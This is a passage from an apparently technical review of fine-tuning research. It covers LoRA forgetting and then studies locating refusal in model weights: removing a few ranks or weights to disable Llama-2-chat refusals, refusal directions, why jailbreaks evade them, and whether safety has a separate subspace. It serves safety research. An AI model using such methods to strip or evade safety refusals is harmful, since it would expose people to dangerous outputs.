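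The learning rate affects how much a model forgets, even when the amount of learning is the same. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) pre-trained small models on English and then trained them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Models trained at a lower rate forgot less English, although the benefit shrank as the rate fell. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting at each step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the training loss. By this bound, a high learning rate risks the most forgetting early in training, when the loss on the new data is still high.

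LoRA users are especially likely to choose a high learning rate, because LoRA's best rate in Biderman's experiments was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. At the higher rates in the RoBERTa experiment, LoRA had many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. When Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral-7B at r = 256 with a learning rate of 0.000025, low enough to avoid intruders, the trained update could be scaled to more than twice its size before the model's predictions of ordinary text became much worse. At a rate of 0.0004, applying just a tenth of the update made them much worse.

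The choice of α can also make LoRA forget more. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high-rank RoBERTa models with α = 8 had more intruders and forgot more than those with α = 2r, at about the same accuracy. The learning rate probably explains why the smaller α was worse even though it scales the update down. If α times the learning rate was the same in both sets of runs, the learning rate at r = 64 was sixteen times higher with α = 8. The scaled product BA would initially grow at the same speed, but A, which seems to contribute to intruders when it is trained, would change much faster.

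Biderman's group also recommends α = 2r at high rank, but their reason is that it improves learning. At r = 256, α = 512 gave better results on code than α = 256 or α = 32 at every learning rate they tried.

### Learning several tasks in sequence

LoRA's advantage on single tasks disappeared when Shuttleworth's group trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a new one. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained its final classification layer, so the scores measure what the rest of the network had retained. LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low rank. Each task added new intruders to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning mostly preserved the original leading directions. With α = 8, high-rank models also forgot much more.

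This experiment shows a risk of merging one update after another. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids that risk, provided the developer knows which adapter to use. The experiment doesn't show that the accumulated intruders caused the loss, because nobody scaled them down afterwards.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for BERT-base, a model similar to RoBERTa. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Since LoRA forgot almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks much less well initially. The result is weak evidence that LoRA is better for learning tasks in sequence.

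### Updates of equal norm

Xie and Alanwar tested whether forgetting depends only on the size of the update or also on which matrices have passed their intruder threshold. They measured forgetting by perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

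The first intervention multiplied whole updates by different strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics at r = 256, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. The median intruder threshold was 1.74 times the trained strength. Across 16 adapters, the median threshold had a correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value.

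Some of this correlation would exist even if intruders were harmless. Both quantities are measured in multiples of the trained strength, so a larger update reaches both points at a lower multiple. In some later tests, perplexity also rose well before the typical matrix had an intruder. For Gemma-2-9B at r = 16, perplexity rose at 0.28 times the median threshold for an intruder.

The equal-norm test is meant to remove the effect of the update's size. Xie and Alanwar applied the update either only to matrices that their formula placed above the threshold or only to those below it, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the matrices above the threshold, and to 39 when they changed those below it.

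The ratio of about 240 exaggerates the difference, because perplexity is exponential in the loss. The loss rose by 7.5 in one case and 2.1 in the other, a ratio of 3.6. Also, at the strength used, which was twice the trained one, 221 of Mistral's 224 matrices were above the threshold, so the comparison group had only three. Changing nearly every matrix could do more damage than changing three, even if the threshold didn't matter.

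Xie and Alanwar argue that their test underestimates the effect, because matching the norm pushed some matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds. This is true, but it also means the test doesn't cleanly separate matrices with intruders from those without.

The results for Qwen are more informative because the groups were closer in size, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. At four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 for the group above the threshold and 2.69 for the group below, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio for Llama was about 1.5. In the linear model of Wang and colleagues, if the inputs varied equally in all directions, updates of equal norm would cause equal forgetting, however concentrated they were. The Qwen and Llama results suggest that where and how an update is concentrated matters beyond its norm, but they give no reason to expect a difference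 close to 240-fold.

### Caps on the strength of the update

Xie and Alanwar also used their thresholds to limit LoRA training. They lowered α separately for each matrix so that the strongest component of its update would end at no more than 0.7 times the critical strength. Choosing α this way requires an earlier training run to estimate how strong the update will become.

The cap reduced the rise in WikiText-2 perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, in Mistral-7B at r = 256, one of the models most prone to intruders. The model also predicted the mathematics data slightly better, with a perplexity of 1.333 instead of 1.427. A looser cap, at 1.3 times the critical strength, made forgetting 30% worse.

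Two simpler changes worked about as well. One was to use the same lower α for every matrix, chosen to match the average strength under the cap. Setting α separately had a 16% advantage in perplexity, but no clear advantage in test accuracy, and Xie and Alanwar regard the two as equivalent within noise. The other was to keep α as it was and halve the learning rate:

| Mistral-7B, r = 256 | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
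|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 62.6% | not reported |
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| LoRA with lower α | 1.77 with the separate caps | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| LoRA with half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

HellaSwag, a test of common sense, measures forgetting here, while GSM8K measures learning. Halving the learning rate gave the best result in every column and reduced the rise in perplexity by 76%, although the differences in accuracy from the versions with lower α are too small to be reliable.

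These experiments strengthen the case that overly strong, concentrated updates cause forgetting. Weakening single intruders in trained models reduced forgetting, and so did training with weaker updates. But the experiments don't show any benefit from treating each matrix differently. The thresholds may still help predict, before training, which models are likely to need a lower α or learning rate.

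The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the threshold is not a sharp boundary between safe and harmful updates. Perplexity rose by only 0.35 under ordinary LoRA, and the cap hardly changed this, but halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 0.14. When Xie and Alanwar increased the strength of weaker matrices towards their thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99. Some of these matrices may have acquired intruders, since intruders tend to appear below the predicted strength in practice. But weaker updates can probably cause some forgetting without intruders.

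## Removal tests: how few weight directions refusal depends on

Weakening a few strong directions can reduce forgetting, and Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on refusal. They removed small parts of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, then counted how many harmful requests the models still refused. They chose these models because the weights were public and Meta had given the models extensive safety training. In the smaller model, removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix ended most refusals and left performance on ordinary tasks nearly unchanged. Meta released both models in 2023, so the result describes older models.

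### Directions that carry refusals

ActSVD ranks a matrix's output directions by how much of the layer's output they account for while the model processes a chosen set of responses. Wei and colleagues used one set that paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals and another that paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

A direction can rank high for refusals without having anything to do with refusing, because refusals and helpful answers need much of the same grammar and vocabulary. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top-ranked safety direction, the 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38, almost to the level of guessing. Three of these tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375.

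They therefore looked for safety-critical ranks only in the part of the leading refusal directions that is perpendicular to the leading directions for ordinary instructions. They did something similar for individual weights, which they call neurons, although most researchers use that word for a whole row or column of a matrix. They scored each weight by how much the model's behaviour would change without it, and excluded weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions.

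For individual weights, it made little difference whether the refusal set contained whole refusals or only their opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". The method may therefore mostly find the weights used to start a refusal. The opening could still determine the rest of the answer, since a model that has begun by apologising is likely to continue refusing.

### The removal results

The main results for Llama-2-7B-chat were:

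| Part removed | Attack success rate (ASR) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 in ordinary use | 0.58 |
| Fewer than 100 ranks per matrix, with utility directions set aside (one case) | 0.71 in ordinary use | 0.58 |
| Less than 3% of individual weights, with utility weights set aside | Close to 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Top-scoring safety weights, with nothing set aside | Complete loss of safety | About 0.35 |
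| Top safety rank, with nothing set aside | Not reported as a number | 0.38 |

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 13B model, where they removed at most 120 of 5,120 ranks. In both models, they separated refusal from utility much better by setting aside what ordinary tasks need than by removing the top safety components directly.

The removed parts are a small share of the model, but they are still numerous. The limit of 100 ranks applies to each matrix, and the 7B model has 224 of these matrices, so the removed parts could total as many as 22,400 rank-one components. Three percent of the weights in the same matrices is about 190 million weights. The result therefore shows that removing a small part of many matrices can disable refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal is located at a single point in the model.

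The case with an accuracy of 0.58 is the strongest evidence, because the model lost no measurable utility. An accuracy "above 0.5" is weaker evidence, because the intact model scored about 0.2 above guessing and a model at exactly 0.5 would have lost almost 40% of that margin.

In the 0.71 case, the ASR was higher under attack, at 0.97 with an adversarial string added to the prompt and 0.91 with manipulated sampling. The three rates are measured differently. The sampling test gives the model five attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts were independent and every request equally difficult, a success rate of 0.38 per attempt would produce the 0.91. Only the ordinary test included a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the request, and this could account for part of the difference.

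Under these attacks, removing less than 1% of the weights severely compromised safety, while accuracy stayed above 0.53. This fits the idea that adversarial prompts and removing weights both reduce the same limited margin of refusal, but the experiment doesn't test that directly.

When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the 7B model's weights at random, accuracy fell below 0.5 and the model became noticeably less safe. General damage can therefore reduce refusals, so a fall in refusals alone is weak evidence that the removed part had a special role. The selected weights differ from random ones in that removing them reduced refusals much more than accuracy.

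In the reverse experiment, removing the weights or ranks least relevant to refusals made the 7B model slightly more resistant to manipulated sampling. In the 13B model, removing individual weights gave a similar small improvement with one scoring method but made the model less robust with the other. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) uses a related idea as a defence, removing weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

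### Necessary for refusal, but not necessarily specific to it

The 7B model refused the harmful requests, but it mostly stopped refusing them once the selected ranks were removed. A removal test like this can show that part of a model is necessary for a behaviour, but not that the part affects only that behaviour.

Wei and colleagues judged utility by one set of ordinary instructions and six question-answering tests. A component could be unimportant for all of these and still help the model apologise, admit that it lacks information or recognise that a text describes a crime. A stricter test would have checked whether the altered model still declined impossible or incomplete requests, because this would reveal whether a removed part was needed for declining in general.

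Neither ActSVD nor removal shows whether a component came from safety training or pre-training. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety has no subspace of its own. There may also be more than one necessary part. If refusal depends on a series of steps, disrupting any one of them will stop it, so a researcher could find several necessary parts in different places. If the model has a backup, removing a part it normally uses may have no effect.

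Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the critical weights did not stop further fine-tuning from weakening refusal, which suggests that fine-tuning can do this by changing other weights. They located the critical weights in two models from one family. In a different model, or in the same architecture with different safety training, refusal could depend on weights in other locations.

### When broken output counts as compliance

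The ASR in these experiments comes from matching refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives a list taken from the same earlier work that Wei and colleagues follow. The list includes several forms of obvious phrases such as "I cannot assist", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A detailed harmful answer containing "is not" would therefore count as a refusal.

The opposite mistake, counting garbled output as a successful attack, matters more for removal tests, because removing weights can easily produce such output. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of a response that is just "####". Wei and colleagues note that removing the top safety components can damage the model's ability to write grammatically, which undermines its refusals. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the "complete loss of safety" may largely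 be a loss of the ability to write, which would also prevent the model from giving useful instructions for a crime.

This explanation is less likely when accuracy stays at 0.58, but the accuracy doesn't rule it out. The usual scoring for these six tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to each of the fixed answers. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it could do well and still produce poor text. To know how many of the apparent successes were harmful answers, someone would need to read the responses or use a grader that separates incoherent text from compliance.

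### MLP layers, attention and the failure of probes

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the parts used for refusals and ordinary answers overlap in different layers. For individual weights, they compared the 5% scoring highest on refusals with the 5% scoring highest on ordinary answers, using the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both groups divided by the number in either. For ranks, they computed the subspace overlap between the 100 leading output directions for each kind of answer. Both measures were lower in the MLP layers, the small networks that process each word separately, than in the attention layers, so refusals and ordinary answers seem to use more distinct parts of the MLPs.

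The shapes of the matrices could explain some of the difference in subspace overlap. Two of the three MLP matrices in each layer of the 7B model have 11,008 outputs instead of 4,096, which lowers the overlap expected by chance from 0.024 to 0.009. The Jaccard index doesn't have this problem, since two random 5% selections would score about 0.026 in a matrix of any size. The finding is more convincing because the two measures agree.

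Another common way to locate a behaviour is to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention modules, to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the probes were over 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the best probes consistently separated refusal from utility less well than removing selected weights did. When model accuracy was the same, removing the heads left the model refusing more often than removing the weights did.

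The probes failed because their task was too easy. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe can tell them apart from the activity of many heads, whether or not the model uses those heads to refuse. A removal test can show that the model depends on this information, which a probe can't do because it only detects that the information is present.

Some attention heads may still matter a great deal for refusal, even if probe accuracy is a poor way to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing a single safety-related head made harmful answers sixteen times as common. But a head is a large unit that probably does several things, so removing one is likely to damage utility more than removing carefully selected single weights.

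### A possible mechanism in the MLPs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, propose a way that a small change to the MLPs could produce refusals. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each instruction combines an operation with the material it applies to. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the combination, as with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb". The model first learned to follow all instructions, and safety training then taught it to answer unsafe ones with a null symbol, the equivalent of a refusal.

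Because they ran both stages themselves, Jain and colleagues could isolate the update ΔW that safety training made. They concentrated on the first MLP matrix in each of the last two layers, since safe and unsafe inputs were most clearly separated in the deeper layers. The update had two properties:

- Its output directions lay mostly in the left null space of the earlier matrix, meaning the output directions along which that matrix produces nothing, or almost nothing.
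- Unsafe inputs had a much larger component along its leading input directions than safe inputs did, so the update hardly affected safe inputs.

A two-by-two example shows how these properties work together. Suppose that before safety training the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so all its outputs lie along the first axis. Safety training adds an update with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). A safe input (1, 0) still gives the output (1, 0), but an unsafe input (1, 1), which used to give the same output, now gives (1, 1). The new component lies along the second axis, where the original matrix produced no output, so later parts of the model can easily tell the two inputs apart and refuse the unsafe one.

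Jain and colleagues describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. In their measurements, the update gives unsafe inputs an additional output in directions that were previously almost empty, rather than making the weights map those inputs to zero.

Much of any update to a matrix with many more outputs than inputs would land in the left null space by chance. The first MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 outputs but only 4,096 inputs, so at least 63% of the squared length of a random output direction lies in the left null space, which contains the directions orthogonal to every output the matrix can produce. Matrix shape also explained the routing part of the updates that Qi and colleagues measured. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is better evidence, because its updates had a much smaller component in the left null space than those from safety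 training.

Another experiment varied the strength of the update. Increasing it from zero to full strength separated safe and unsafe inputs more and more clearly. Beyond full strength, the model trained with the weakest method became more robust against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and kept its performance on safe inputs. This is good causal evidence that the update produces the refusal behaviour in the artificial model.

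This mechanism may also explain why jailbreaks work. If a few input directions trigger refusal, the model will not refuse a harmful request that has little component along them. Inputs from successful attacks had little component along the update's input directions, so the model processed them much as it processed safe inputs.

It is less certain that large models work the same way. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and a similar alignment with the null space when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. But chat models are trained to follow instructions and hold conversations as well as to refuse, so these comparisons can't isolate the changes due to safety training.

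### One refusal direction or several

In the artificial model, safety training concentrated the activations of unsafe inputs along one direction. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix was about 62% of the sum of all its singular values, compared with 12% for safe inputs. Similarly, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in a real chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Suppressing it made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

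This finding corresponds to a low-rank change in the weights, because matrices in different layers add their outputs to a shared vector. Suppressing one direction of that vector takes a rank-one change in each matrix that contributes to it, far fewer than the 100 ranks per matrix in Wei and colleagues' test. The two results don't conflict, because ActSVD orders directions by the size of the outputs they carry, not by how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The 100 ranks are therefore an upper limit on how many someone has to remove.

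Even a single direction isn't entirely specific to refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that suppressing it usually has little effect on standard tests, except TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. They measured a drop on this test from 61.1 to 52.8 for Gemma 2 9B and from 52.8 to 48.7 for Llama 3 8B.

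Their main finding is that refusal has more than one such direction. They searched for concept cones, which are sets of directions made by combining a few perpendicular ones with non-negative weights. With two perpendicular directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Suppressing any direction in a refusal cone should reduce refusals, and strengthening it should increase them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, but they declined more slowly in larger Qwen models.

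Perpendicular directions may still be parts of one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that suppressing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore looked for pairs in which suppressing either direction left the other's strength in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, although each new one affected refusal less than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them together reduced refusals further, as one would expect if they were parts of partly separate mechanisms. The evidence for complete separation is weaker, because the search used the same target responses for every direction.

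Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks, then applied the SVD to a linear approximation of the resulting change in its activations. In each of the first ten layers, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change. The number of directions needed to account for the change was highest around layer 20. The dominant direction in the later layers predicted whether the model would refuse, and directions that accounted for less of the change corresponded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, which many jailbreaks rely on.

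That experiment shows the effect of one additional round of safety training on a model that already refused plainly harmful requests. Recognising disguised harmful requests was therefore probably a larger part of what the model learned than it would be in a first round of safety training. This may be one reason the smaller directions had such recognisable meanings.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more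 requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

The cosines suggest that this is because the directions share a common part. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance. If each direction consisted of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the common part made up half of each direction's squared length. Joad and colleagues found evidence of this structure when they broke the activations down into simpler features, some of which were active in many kinds of refusal and others only in particular styles or subjects. Part of the similarity could also come from their method, because they calculated most of the directions by comparison with the same harmless prompts.

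Their suppression experiment includes the kind of control that Wei and colleagues' test lacked. Suppressing the direction for harmful requests almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. In the main test set, the unmodified model declined 50% of the requests it should have declined. If the starting rate was the same in the suppression experiment, most of these non-safety refusals remained. The direction is therefore at least partly specific to harm.

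Studies disagree over whether refusal depends on one direction or several, but even five dimensions are a tiny part of an activation space with thousands. The later studies do change how to interpret a successful removal, because finding one direction that refusal depends on doesn't show that a model has no others.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the ActSVD removal test on a newer model. The closest follow-up is by Li and colleagues, who applied Wei and colleagues' two methods for scoring individual weights to the original Llama-2 models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested whether the methods select the same weights when the harmful requests come from a different dataset, but didn't remove those weights.

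Li and colleagues tested whether two methods for finding safety weights select the same weights across ten datasets. They divided the number of weights selected every time by the number selected at least once, so a method that always chose the same weights would score 1. One method scored 0.28–0.46 and the other 0.55–0.72. After they excluded the weights important for utility, the scores fell to 0.15–0.26 and 0.25–0.37. Results for Mistral and Qwen were similar to those for Llama-2. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that is independent of the data.

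This measure is strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten selections. If the selections had a common core and every other weight appeared in only one of them, a score of 0.29, one of the lowest for Llama-2-7B-chat, would mean that the core made up about 80% of each selection. If the other weights overlapped more, the core would be smaller, but it couldn't be less than 29%. The scores are therefore compatible with a substantial common core, and random selections of this kind would score almost zero.

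However, the selection does depend on the data. When each dataset covered only one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the selections were more similar for types of harm with more similar requests (correlation between 0.51 and 0.77). Some of the weights that look critical for safety may therefore be important for processing a particular subject. This is a reason to repeat removal tests with different kinds of harmful requests from those used to choose the weights. Wei and colleagues tested on new requests, but drew them from the same collection.

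Two other recent studies removed parts of newer models and counted broken output separately from refusals. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed 30 components that had seemed critical for refusal from a model that compression had already stripped of half its weights. The model then gave genuine refusals to 32.5% of requests, compared with 32.6% after random components were removed, so refusal didn't depend on those 30 in particular. However, these components are a different kind of unit from Wei and colleagues' ranks, and the compressed model may not refuse in the same way as the original.

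*Imprint Reader* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B by removing 0.5% of the rows of its weight matrices, chosen either to maintain refusals or to relax them. Removing rows chosen to maintain refusals raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%, and removing rows chosen to relax them lowered it to 55.4%. The responses remained readable. Both changes went in the intended direction, which most comparison methods did not achieve. The fall of 2.5 points is very small compared with the collapse in Llama-2-chat, but differences in the models, selection methods and amount removed could each explain the gap, so it isn't evidence that newer models are harder to damage.

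## Projection and overlap tests: whether safety has a subspace of its own

Removing a small part of the weights can end refusal, but that part may also serve other purposes. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether any set of weight directions affects only safety. Several defences assume that such a set exists, so that a developer can protect it while the rest of the model learns a new task. In four experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they found no directions that affected safety without also affecting ordinary learning.

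The projection and overlap tests use two conditions to define a safety subspace. First, updates that strengthen or weaken safety should lie mostly inside it. Second, updates for unrelated tasks should hardly overlap with it, and projecting those updates onto the subspace should leave the model's safety unchanged.

### Building the candidate subspaces

The candidates come from two kinds of update. The alignment update, Δ_A, is the difference between a developer's aligned model and its base model. It includes everything the developer taught the model after pre-training, not only safety. To get a narrower update, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. The safety update, Δ_S, is the difference between such a safety-tuned model and its base model.

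For each weight matrix, they took the k leading output directions of Δ_A or Δ_S as the columns of U_k and formed the projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. Further fine-tuning of the aligned or safety-tuned model then gave a task update Δ_T, which the projection splits in two:

Δ_T = P_kΔ_T + (I − P_k)Δ_T.

Parallel projection adds only P_kΔ_T to the weights, which is the part of the task update Δ_T that lies along the candidate directions. Orthogonal projection adds only the rest, (I − P_k)Δ_T. The energy-kept ratio is the share of Δ_T's squared norm that remains after projection.

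One control, Random-K, used k directions picked at random from the singular directions of the same alignment or safety update. The other, Random, used a random subspace of the same size. A random half of the directions should keep about half of the squared norm.

The useful task was trained on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA, and the harmful task on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Both runs were full fine-tuning for one epoch at the same learning rate. Each step used 32 examples, so the mathematics run took 625 steps and the harmful run took 125. Utility was measured by accuracy on GSM8K. To measure harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to about 500 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

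### Leading alignment directions strengthen both kinds of update

For both useful and harmful updates, the energy-kept ratio rose linearly with the number of directions, and the leading alignment directions kept no more of an update's energy than random directions did. Harmful training therefore did not concentrate its changes in the directions that alignment had changed most.

The leading directions did have more effect on behaviour. The table shows the scores when parallel projection kept half of the directions:

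| Model | GSM8K, before → after full update | Leading half | Random-K, Random | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Leading half | Random-K, Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53, 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78, 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62, 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74, 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53, 1.48 |
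| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23, 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37, 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09, 2.15 |

In all five models, the leading half gave higher accuracy than either control after useful training, and higher harmfulness after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is simply sensitive to change in these directions, whatever the training teaches.

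But the leading half's advantage over the controls was larger for harmfulness than for accuracy. Averaged over the models, it kept 54% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 31% for the controls, and 47% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 34%. In Llama-2-7B, it raised harmfulness by 0.87, more than twice as much as either control, but its advantage in accuracy was one percentage point.

This is roughly what we would expect if the alignment directions were partly specific to safety. But the difference could also arise because the harmful data are conversational questions and answers, like much of what alignment teaches, while the useful data are mathematics. The accuracy differences are also small enough to be noise, since chance alone moves a score on GSM8K's 1,319 questions by about a percentage point. The results support the claim that the leading directions matter for both kinds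 of learning, but not the claim that they matter equally.

### Filtering an update trained on mixed data

Developers are more likely to encounter harmful examples hidden in useful data than a purely harmful dataset. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then used orthogonal projection to remove the leading alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together as the projection removed more. If harmfulness had its own directions, it should have fallen faster than accuracy. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than random removal did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as random removal. The team concludes that this kind of filter can improve safety only by reducing utility proportionally.

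The published table for this experiment doesn't match that description. Its scores rise from left to right towards those of the full update, and its caption refers to parallel projection, so the columns almost certainly give the share of directions kept rather than removed. For two of the three models in the main text, the accuracies for the leading directions are also identical to those from training on maths alone. The appendix gives slightly different values, which are probably correct.

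In the appendix, keeping the leading half of the directions preserved, on average over the five models, 37% of the gain in accuracy and 38% of the rise in harmfulness. The controls preserved 36% and 27%. The leading directions therefore had almost no advantage for accuracy and a modest one for harmfulness, which is unexpected given the text's account of removing them. But the results of keeping and removing directions can differ, because the effects of the two parts need not add up to the effect of the whole update. Some harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B also match those from purely harmful training, which may be another copying error, but leaving that model out hardly changes the pattern.

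No version of the filter came close to separating accuracy from harmfulness. For Qwen2.5-3B, a successful filter would have kept accuracy near 0.73 and returned harmfulness to 1.47. Keeping the leading half gave an accuracy of 0.65 and a harmfulness score of 1.69. Keeping random halves gave an accuracy of 0.64 and harmfulness scores of 1.62 and 1.57.

General damage to the models doesn't explain the result either. Ponkshe and colleagues checked two models, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one point across all the projections. The models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they hadn't become safe by refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers tested.

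### Useful and harmful updates overlap

Safety could still have a subspace outside the leading alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. For each update, they kept the fewest leading output directions that captured a chosen share of its squared norm. They then computed the overlap between the resulting subspaces for three pairs of updates: useful with harmful, useful with alignment, and harmful with alignment.

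If there were a safety subspace, alignment and harmful training should both use it, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. Every pair among alignment, harmful training and mathematics training overlapped more than chance, but in every layer of every model, at least one other pair overlapped more than alignment and harmful training did. In the aligned models, mathematics and harmful training overlapped most.

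Ponkshe and colleagues use the negated alignment update, −Δ_A, in this test because adding it to an aligned model would restore the base model. The sign doesn't affect the score, because Δ_A and −Δ_A have the same singular directions. The overlap therefore doesn't show whether an update undoes alignment or takes it further.

The useful and harmful updates might also look alike simply because both start from the same aligned model and use the same optimiser and learning rate. The alignment update, by contrast, starts from the base model and comes from the developer's much longer training.

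Shared subject matter can't account for the results on safety-tuned models, where the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update. The harmful update overlapped with it much less, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset. Training length might matter more, since the mathematics run had five times as many steps as the harmful one.

The chance level can also vary between pairs, because some updates need more directions than others to reach the same share of their norm. A ranking of pairs is informative only if it is based on how far each pair exceeds its own chance level.

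The overlap can be above chance even though the energy-kept ratio was no higher for alignment directions than for random ones, if the shared directions hold only a small part of each update's squared norm. In that case, neither measure would be good at detecting a safety component that is small but has a large effect on behaviour.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They gave models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition mathematics, harmful questions from BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. They recorded the hidden state of the last generated token at every layer and compared the leading subspaces. The subspaces for harmful and mathematical prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than the subspaces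 for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The result was the same when they used earlier tokens, and when they replaced the mathematics with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

This is evidence against a subspace found only in the activations of harmful prompts, but a linear classifier may still be able to tell the prompts apart. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the subspace overlap is 1, yet the first coordinate separates the two pairs perfectly. The leading direction of any set of prompts also tends to lie close to the set's average activation unless researchers subtract that average first, and very different texts can share a similar average.

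Other experiments do find this kind of separation, as Wei and colleagues' probes did in most attention heads. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that different kinds of content form linearly separable groups, most clearly in deeper layers and when the prompt calls for aligned behaviour. A classifier trained on the final layer also improved refusal of malicious requests, but it was a small neural network, which can work without linear separability.

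Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing the activations along one direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that a subspace encodes only safety and remains in place when the model learns something new. The dominant refusal direction that Pan and colleagues found is compatible with their position, since a direction that controls refusal needn't be stable or exclusive to safety.

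### How much safety training the updates contain

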